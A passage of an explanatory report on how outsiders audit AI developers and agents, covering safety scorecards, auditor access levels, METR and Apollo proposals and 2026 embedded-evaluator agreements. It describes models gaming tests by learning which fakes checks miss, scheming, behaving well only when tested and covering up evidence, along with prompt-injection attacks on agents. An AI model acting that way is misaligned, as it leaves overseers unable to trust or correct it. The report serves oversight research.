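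A change of sample can produce an apparent improvement even if developers change nothing. In the first edition, 13 systems (19.4%) had a policy. Suppose all 13 came from large companies, and the next edition kept them, dropped 37 systems that had no policy and made no other changes. The share with a policy would rise from 19% to 43%.

The questions changed as well. Only nine fields stayed the same between editions, and Casper and colleagues recorded missing information as "none" or "unknown", categories that do not match the later edition's "none" and "none found". The response rate fell from 36% to 23%, but this may not reflect a change among companies. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the academic groups in the first edition, which had been more willing to reply.

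Establishing a trend would require tracking the same agents under the same definitions. This is difficult when products disappear as quickly as OpenAI's Atlas did, but even a small group of surviving agents would provide better evidence than the two totals.

### The wider scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build the model, its properties and risks, and its use after release. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

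The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored models rather than agents, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and IBM's Granite 3.3. A developer can be very open about how it trained a model and still leave out what an agent's users most need to know. IBM, for example, had the highest score in the Transparency Index's history, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop its agent, watsonx Orchestrate, while it was running.

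The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and some of the latest fall reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. Individual disclosures are better evidence that developers have become less open. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score remained among the highest. An auditor can make the same comparison for any developer by checking whether it still publishes a specific fact for its newer products that it published for earlier ones.

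The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

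Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C is the average of two Cs or of an A and an F.

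The 37 indicators do not cover agents separately either. None is specifically about an agent's permissions, sandbox or resistance to prompt injection, and companies that build agents on other firms' models, such as Perplexity and HubSpot, are not included. One indicator covers how companies monitor and control their models during internal use, which the AI Agent Index leaves out. A few others have little to do with how safely a company works. For example, the institute asks whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, but a developer could reject that call and still test its agents thoroughly.

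SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve of them. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. The paper judges each framework's content against practices from other high-risk industries, whereas METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a framework can look nearly complete in METR's comparison and weak in this one.

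These ratings measure what a company has committed to in writing. In an earlier round in 2025, Google DeepMind scored only 20%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the company did some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies. The score is fair as a rating of commitments, but it would be misleading as a measure of Google's safety work.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, and its own experts gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Both organisations put Anthropic first, but they shared much of the evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

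| Scorecard | Latest edition | What it assesses | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues | Agents as of 31 December 2025 | 45 facts about each of 30 products, without an overall score | Yes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues | December 2025 | What 13 companies disclose about their main model | No |
| AI Safety Index, by the Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Safety practices of nine companies | Only as part of a company's wider record |
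| SaferAI's ratings, including the study by Stelling and colleagues | Study in December 2025, ratings updated in July 2026 | Commitments in published safety frameworks | No |

### Silence, contradiction and practice

An auditor may find nothing about a safety practice because the company doesn't do it, does it without publishing anything, or published something the auditor missed. Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework for only one of the five agents whose developers are incorporated in China, but they caution that the developers of the others may have unpublished policies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem with its grades, since it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

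An auditor can base a finding on a developer's silence when the criterion requires publication, as in the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI. Otherwise, contradictions between a developer's public documents are usually stronger evidence than silence. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. An auditor can verify this by comparing the old and new policies, if someone kept the old ones. Staufer and colleagues archived every web page they cited, and an auditor should do the same on the first day, before the company knows which pages matter.

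A company's account can also contradict someone else's. Anthropic states that its web crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. The Index's entry for Claude Code notes this claim but also cites site operators' reports of heavy crawling that, in some cases, appeared to ignore their preferences until new rules took effect. The documents show that the accounts conflict, but an auditor would need the websites' server logs and Anthropic's records to find out who is right.

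Documents are weakest as evidence that a company follows the practice it describes. Suppose a company states on its help page that its expense agent asks the user before submitting any claim. An annotator would correctly record that the agent requires approval. But the approval prompt might have stopped working after last week's update, or it might not appear when a claim arrives through an automatic workflow. The help page would be the same in either case, so reading it more carefully or having a third annotator check it would not reveal the problem.

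The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which limits some of its conclusions. In the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, reviewers described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. But the examples include a lack of measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for action, which are mostly faults in the frameworks themselves. Public evidence can support criticism of those faults, but it can rarely show that a company ignores a good framework unless an employee, a journalist or an incident reveals it.

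Scoring companies on their documents can also reward them for writing more. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and acknowledge that the scores partly reflect the effort a company puts in. A small developer with careful engineers and no policy staff could rank below a large one with policy staff and less careful engineers. The effort still has some value to the public, because companies in the 2024 edition published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which outsiders could then check or quote back to them.

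The best argument for these indexes is that they don't need a developer's consent. In 2026, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, but the institute graded all four anyway. A company that refuses an audit may avoid a critical report, so audits that depend on consent will tend to cover the developers with the least to hide. An index can include the others. Companies also can't delay an index by arguing over a contract or remove a paragraph before publication, and anyone who doubts an entry can check the web page it is based on.

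Indexes can also put companies under public pressure, which is one of the Future of Life Institute's stated aims. Axios covered the latest edition of the institute's index under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It is less clear whether such coverage changes what companies do. The institute has graded companies since 2024, and its reviewers still found the leading ones backing away from their promises.

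An index is a good starting point for an auditor with better access, and Casper and colleagues intended theirs partly to help auditors decide what to examine. The 2025 edition lists four agents that act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office work. The auditor could ask each developer whether a stop control exists, then start a long task and try to interrupt it. An ordinary customer account might be enough for that test. The auditor would need the developer's logs to find out whether the control worked when real customers needed it.

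## What access an auditor needs

An auditor may ask for three kinds of access: use of the system, the internals of the model, and the company's records (including logs) and staff. Each helps the auditor answer different questions, and a company may readily grant one but have good reasons to hesitate over another.

### Using the agent, looking inside it and asking the company

In a "black-box" test, the auditor only uses the system, giving it inputs and watching what it does. An ordinary customer account allows this, but slowly. A developer can offer much more through an API, which lets the auditor's software send requests automatically. The developer can raise the limit on requests, include earlier versions of the model, or switch off some safeguards.

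A model's internals include its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. An auditor can use the weights to train the model further and check whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability, and can search the activations for signs of deception that don't appear in the output. Full access to the internals is called "white-box" and partial access "grey-box". Raw reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers or acts, exposes some of its inner workings, but Brundage and colleagues classify it as black-box access, presumably because a developer can provide it through an API without sharing the weights.

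The company's records include the scaffold's code, test logs, incident reports and release decisions. Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why someone ran the same test three times.

A developer can give an auditor access only to what it controls, so an auditor examining the weights of the models behind Perplexity's Comet would also need the cooperation of the companies that made those models.

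Deeper access costs more and exposes more secrets, so it makes sense to ask for the least that can answer the question. For the expense agent, that might look like this:

| Question | Least access | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent ask before it submits a claim? | A customer account | Whether it also asks under settings the auditor didn't try |
| How often do instructions hidden in receipts succeed? | API access to the complete agent | Whether more skilled attackers would succeed more often |
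| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | API access to a version without them | Whether further training would bring out more |
| Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? | Raw reasoning, and often activations | Whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the model |
| Did the company test the build it released? | Test logs, build identifiers and the release record | Whether the test was any good |
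| Do approval prompts stop real mistakes? | Logs of customers' sessions | What the customers intended |
| Could an engineer delay an unsafe release? | Release records and private interviews | Whether people spoke freely |

The minimum access an auditor needs also depends on what the auditor finds. With only a customer account, an auditor can disprove a promise that the agent always asks before submitting a claim by seeing it submit one without asking. If the agent asks every time, the auditor would want to read the permission code before concluding that it always will.

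The argument for examining a model's internals predates most AI agents. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, supported it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), arguing that an evaluator should establish both how a model behaves and why. Apollo Research (2026) later added that a model able to recognise a test could appear harmless during it, which would make outputs alone weaker evidence.

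An auditor can learn something from a developer's records without using the system. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they did not test the monitoring, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

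### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine the kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the audit lasts longer, and the auditor gets more access and relies less on the developer's unverified claims.

| Level | Duration | Evidence | What the auditor still takes on trust | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with raw reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews about who is responsible for what | Most of what the company states, including that practice matches its documents | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
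| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No group yet; early pilots at the leading companies |
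| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | No group yet; possibly international agreements |

Suppose the company behind the expense agent also trained its model. At AAL-1, an auditor might attack the agent through an API for three weeks and report that no hidden instruction succeeded. If the company had supplied a safer build than the one its customers use, the auditor would probably not notice. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare statistical signatures of the two models to confirm that they match, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check how it decided to release the agent. At AAL-3, automatic monitoring would reveal that an engineer had given the agent an email tool, and the earlier finding would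 no longer apply. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company has the money and motive to cheat, perhaps by running a second version on undeclared computers.

Brundage and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that companies should aim for AAL-2 if within the past year they have produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time, but they leave the exact criteria open. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

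The levels are most useful for showing how far readers can trust a reassuring finding. "We found no evidence of a problem" means little after three weeks with an API and much more after two years with every log. Real audits don't always fit the scale. Jurkovic and colleagues read an unredacted internal argument about risk, which belongs at AAL-2, but lacked even the API access of AAL-1. Either label would mislead readers, so an auditor should list the access obtained as well as any level claimed.

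### METR's proposal for unreleased models

Outside testers may get less than a week or more than 20 working days to examine a model before its release, and they usually test something close to the version customers will receive. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate basis for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. The company's staff may already be using it as an agent with access to valuable systems, and someone could steal it.

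On 14 October 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposed a way to assess the risk that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. It separates three questions: how the models tend to behave, whether a company's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

For the question about behaviour, the assessor first surveys the serious misbehaviour that has occurred in training, tests and internal use, then asks whether that record understates the risk. Suppose a model in training begins to fake test results, and the company penalises every fake its checks detect until they detect none. The model may have stopped faking, or it may have learned which fakes the checks miss, and the incident count would be the same either way.

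An auditor needs all three kinds of access to tell these apart. For the survey, it needs incident reports and transcripts of what the models did. For the follow-up, it needs the history of what the company rewarded and penalised, earlier versions of the model to compare with the latest one, raw reasoning, and engineers who can explain why they changed the training. METR has had part of this access before, when four companies gave it access to internal models with their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

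The amount of text is a practical obstacle. Models process text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to read a trillion tokens of transcripts, so another AI model has to do most of the reading. At 400 million input tokens a minute, one pass would take about 42 hours. At a hundredth of that rate, it would take almost six months, and the company might have replaced the model under review by then.

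A rate limit can therefore make a survey impossible, even when the company has granted access to every transcript. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, a single pass would also cost $1 million, about as much as the low estimate for an entire AAL-2 audit, and a new question might require another pass. METR's proposal is realistic mainly if the developer supplies the computing capacity. The auditor should also be wary of using the model under review, or a closely related one, to read the transcripts, since it might overlook its own misbehaviour. The auditor could roughly estimate how much the reading model misses by checking a random sample by hand and testing whether the model finds planted examples.

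The transcripts themselves may also be incomplete or altered, and then even a complete search of them would be of little use. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their activity as critical security infrastructure.

### Apollo's case for following the training

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued for examining the training run. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. An evaluator who sees only the final version may find the model well behaved without learning whether scheming appeared halfway through training, what the developer did about it, or whether staff were using the model at the time.

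Apollo's design for this work starts from a claim by the developer, for example that it never penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. An embedded evaluator could read the code that set the rewards, check it against the logs of the training run and question the engineers. Outsiders would get a more credible answer than the company's own word. Because the evaluator would publish only the conclusion, competitors would not learn how the company trains its models.

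Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders realistically could, but argues that detecting scheming takes skills that building a model does not. Because these skills do little to distinguish one company's product from another's, a specialist organisation could develop them once and use them at several companies. This would require outside assessments to become normal practice across the industry, since a single cooperative developer could not support the necessary expertise.

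Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra also argues that standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see.

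This objection is more serious for some claims than for others. Evaluators can check whether a company penalised a model's reasoning by examining code and logs, and two competent evaluators should reach the same answer. Readers lose little if they see only the conclusion, provided they know what access the evaluator had. But two experts with identical access could disagree about whether a model is unlikely to resist human control, so a conclusion published without its evidence mostly reflects which experts the company invited. Apollo's design suits narrow factual claims well, but Cotra is right that outsiders need to see much more of the evidence for broad ones.

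Not every developer needs an evaluator who follows each training run. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a middle course of testing when risk is likely to rise. This includes when a model surpasses the previous best on general tests, and when a developer makes a major change after release, such as adding a tool, giving the model a longer memory for text or letting customers retrain it. Developments elsewhere can also justify a new test, such as the release of better software for turning models into agents.

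### What access costs

A developer that opens its systems to auditors creates another way for secrets to leak. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier AI companies that have already lost research secrets to theft. Stolen weights are especially serious because a thief can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Trade secrets can make an audit's findings hard to verify even when nothing leaks. The conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, and slowing a race between AI companies is a respectable aim, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

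Evaluators also need to keep some information private. A developer that sees a private set of test questions could train its next model on them, which would make a good score meaningless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat privacy as something both sides need. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look for safeguards that would let outsiders examine a model's internals remotely while protecting both the evaluator and the model's data.

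An audit also takes up staff time. Thirty one-hour interviews would hardly trouble a large company, but preparing a test environment, finding old logs and answering follow-up questions takes longer. Much of that work falls on the few engineers who know the system, often in the weeks before a release. A small agent developer might find this harder to manage than the auditor's fee.

The evaluator's own security also matters. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two incidents at METR in the spring of 2026. In March, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running agents on a personal cloud computer. The researcher had put the agents' control page behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written software silently disabled the login and left the page open for several days. An attacker found the page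 and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model and charges the account. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's provider had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments use so many tokens and it had set no spending cap.

In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way to query unpublished data through its public transcript website. The database also contained data about sensitive models, which should not have been stored there. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same spot in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

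METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and calls both near-misses. It has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems and added spending alerts. Neither mistake was unusual, and the consequences could have been much worse if the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model. Developers are entitled to ask auditors for evidence of good security, just as auditors ask developers for it.

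### When to bring in outsiders, and how to limit the risk

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by several leading AI companies. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a capability threshold, when a company introduces a new kind of safeguard, and when a test requires specialised or classified knowledge. Outsiders can confirm the company's own work, test its claims by different methods, or supply missing expertise. For a model far from any threshold, the Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough.

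Confirming a test result can require very different levels of access. An assessor who reviews a test's design needs only documents but, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, can't catch errors that arise when the test is run. Repeating the test can catch those errors, but it requires nearly the same version of the model and a full description of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. It also takes time and computing power, some methods may be too sensitive to share, and a model may give different answers on different runs. Assessors therefore more often repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

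This is a sensible way to ration scarce assessors, but it relies largely on the company's own tests to determine whether a model seems close enough to a threshold to justify outside assessment. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the company may never invite the assessors who could have found the error. Capability thresholds also leave out most everyday failures of agents, and the Forum's report does not claim to cover auditing in general, so its advice is a poor guide to when a company should let someone check an expense agent.

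Working on site could reduce the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored company devices or work at the company's offices under controlled conditions. Abdullahi (2026) reported that Anthropic has given METR staff employee-level access to its systems. The team of six also received company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026). This arrangement would make an incident like the one in March less likely, because the credentials would stay off personal computers. It would protect against another exposed database only if the data never left the company. However, the developer may be able to watch what the auditor looks for, and could in principle prepare for the next test.

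Software may eventually protect both sides. The non-profit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, has tried running evaluations inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden from the rest of the computer. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use. For now, a company worried about how much any one auditor learns can divide the work, with one auditor examining the model's weights and another reading the release decisions. This limits what a single leak could reveal, but someone still has to see enough of both to notice if they conflict.

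Access can also start narrow and widen as needed. For the expense agent, the auditor might start with a customer account and a test workspace. If a hidden instruction succeeds there, the company shares the scaffold's code and the logs of similar attempts. If the logs suggest that the model is concealing what it did, the auditor gets its raw reasoning and training records. Most audits would end before the most sensitive stage. However, a company could refuse further access just as the evidence became unfavorable, so the agreement should specify in advance which findings trigger each stage.

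## Who pays the auditor, who publishes and who can end the work

The agreement that gives an auditor access also settles who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine and for how long, what the company may remove from the report, and who can end the work early. A bad term on any of these points can distort a finding even if everyone tells the truth.

### How contract terms distort findings

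Suppose the company that sells the expense agent hires an auditor to measure how often instructions hidden in receipts make the agent file false claims. The company can choose a firm known for lenient reports, and a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to describe a serious fault as minor. An auditor who refuses payment avoids that pressure but still needs the company's permission to audit the agent again.

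The company could also limit the scope to receipts that users upload, even though the agent also reads receipts that arrive by email. If no attack succeeded, the report would be accurate, but many customers would assume it covered both. If the company gives the auditor three days instead of three months, the agent will probably look safer, because the auditor can try published attacks but has little time to invent new ones. A finding that arrives after the release can't influence the decision to release.

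A company has good reason to remove a working attack from a public report. If it can also remove the attack's success rate, readers may see little more than mild recommendations. The auditor can reduce this problem if it has the right to say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. In its report on the risks of agents inside four AI companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the conclusions rest on missing evidence they can't check.

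A veto over publication is worse, because readers learn about it only from the reviews that the company lets the reviewers publish. If a company commissioned five reviews and vetoed the two most critical, the public would see three fairly favourable reviews and have no reason to suspect there were others. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review of its risk report or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

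Editing rights are harder to judge. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary for the model's system card. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. By signing off, METR stood behind every sentence, but readers can't tell what the first draft contained. METR handled this better in May, when it reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged the evidence inadequate. METR (2026) published its original review and a version updated for the company's planned corrections, with an appendix on the differences.

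A company that can end an audit at any time can do so when the evidence starts to look bad for it. The auditor is then left with an unfinished investigation and perhaps no right to publish it. This risk may also make an auditor more hesitant to make requests the company would dislike. Financial auditing has a rule that partly addresses the problem. A public company in the United States must announce its auditor's departure within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. An auditor of an AI developer could ask for a similar contract term, giving it the right to publish its findings so far and the date the work stopped.

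### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Outsiders would need some way to confirm a slowdown, so Amodei proposed that each leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic promised to give this access whether or not its competitors did.

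Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that, under the pledge, evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access" and links it to the alarm that followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

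On 29 September six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". He said that outside auditors would follow the companies' internal risk reviews and that each board would independently review the auditors' reports (*Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, The Hitavada, 2026).

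Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* notes that federal legislation could follow, but a "morally binding" agreement gives nobody the power to punish a breach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On its own, a promise of audits and board review also leaves a company free to choose a friendly auditor and show the report only to its directors. A company could give the promise legal force by writing it into its safety framework, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

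### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted

Anthropic's first agreement was with a consulting firm, Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 18 September, announced that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic was paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

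Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's test of independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass, since it is so large that losing one client would hardly threaten it. But the managers of a new evaluation business with one prominent customer could still feel dependent on that customer. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in their confidence in the technology.

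METR's new terms were better than those of the earlier review. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). METR's heavily redacted November assessment shows that this right can matter a great deal even without a veto.

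On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR also had a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, would review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

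Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but customers should not treat its results as independent findings.

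### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, gives the clearest account of the terms an assessor accepted. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff would work at OpenAI's offices and assess the tests that OpenAI runs on a model after its main training. They would see selected tests, many transcripts, OpenAI's written arguments for safety, and the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

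Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work. Each team member also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a well-known critic, so it would be useful for the final report to mention any rejections.

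Transluce can ask for more access to expand the scope during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee is separate from the managers whose work is under review, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure.

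Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If OpenAI's tests caught deception reliably in a released model but missed it in a newer internal one, the committee would receive the complete findings, while the public would see only the results for the released model. A favourable public report is therefore not evidence about the internal models that OpenAI's staff are using.

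The announcement does not explain what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The prospect of this further work gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even without payment.

| | September pledges | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
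|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Employee-like, according to Anthropic | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests; not employee-like, according to Transluce |
| Length | Ongoing, in Amodei's pledge | Began in October | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | Evaluators may publish, in Amodei's pledge | No company veto | Two public reports | Public report, without results on internal-only models |
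| Redaction | Not merely because a finding is unfavourable, in Amodei's pledge | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

On these terms, Anthropic has come much closer to its pledge than OpenAI has. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to employees shows assessors what they have failed to ask about.

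Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees also have conditions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, and Apollo can find no record of the failure. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. That is better than reporting nothing, but an engineer who expects OpenAI to join the conversation may never mention the failure.

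OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research called for access equivalent to an employee's in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September. Seven weeks later, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it accepted "scoped rules of access" and described its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. This is a reasonable compromise for a pilot, but it would be a poor one if the same limits on access became permanent.

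### Can METR check Anthropic?

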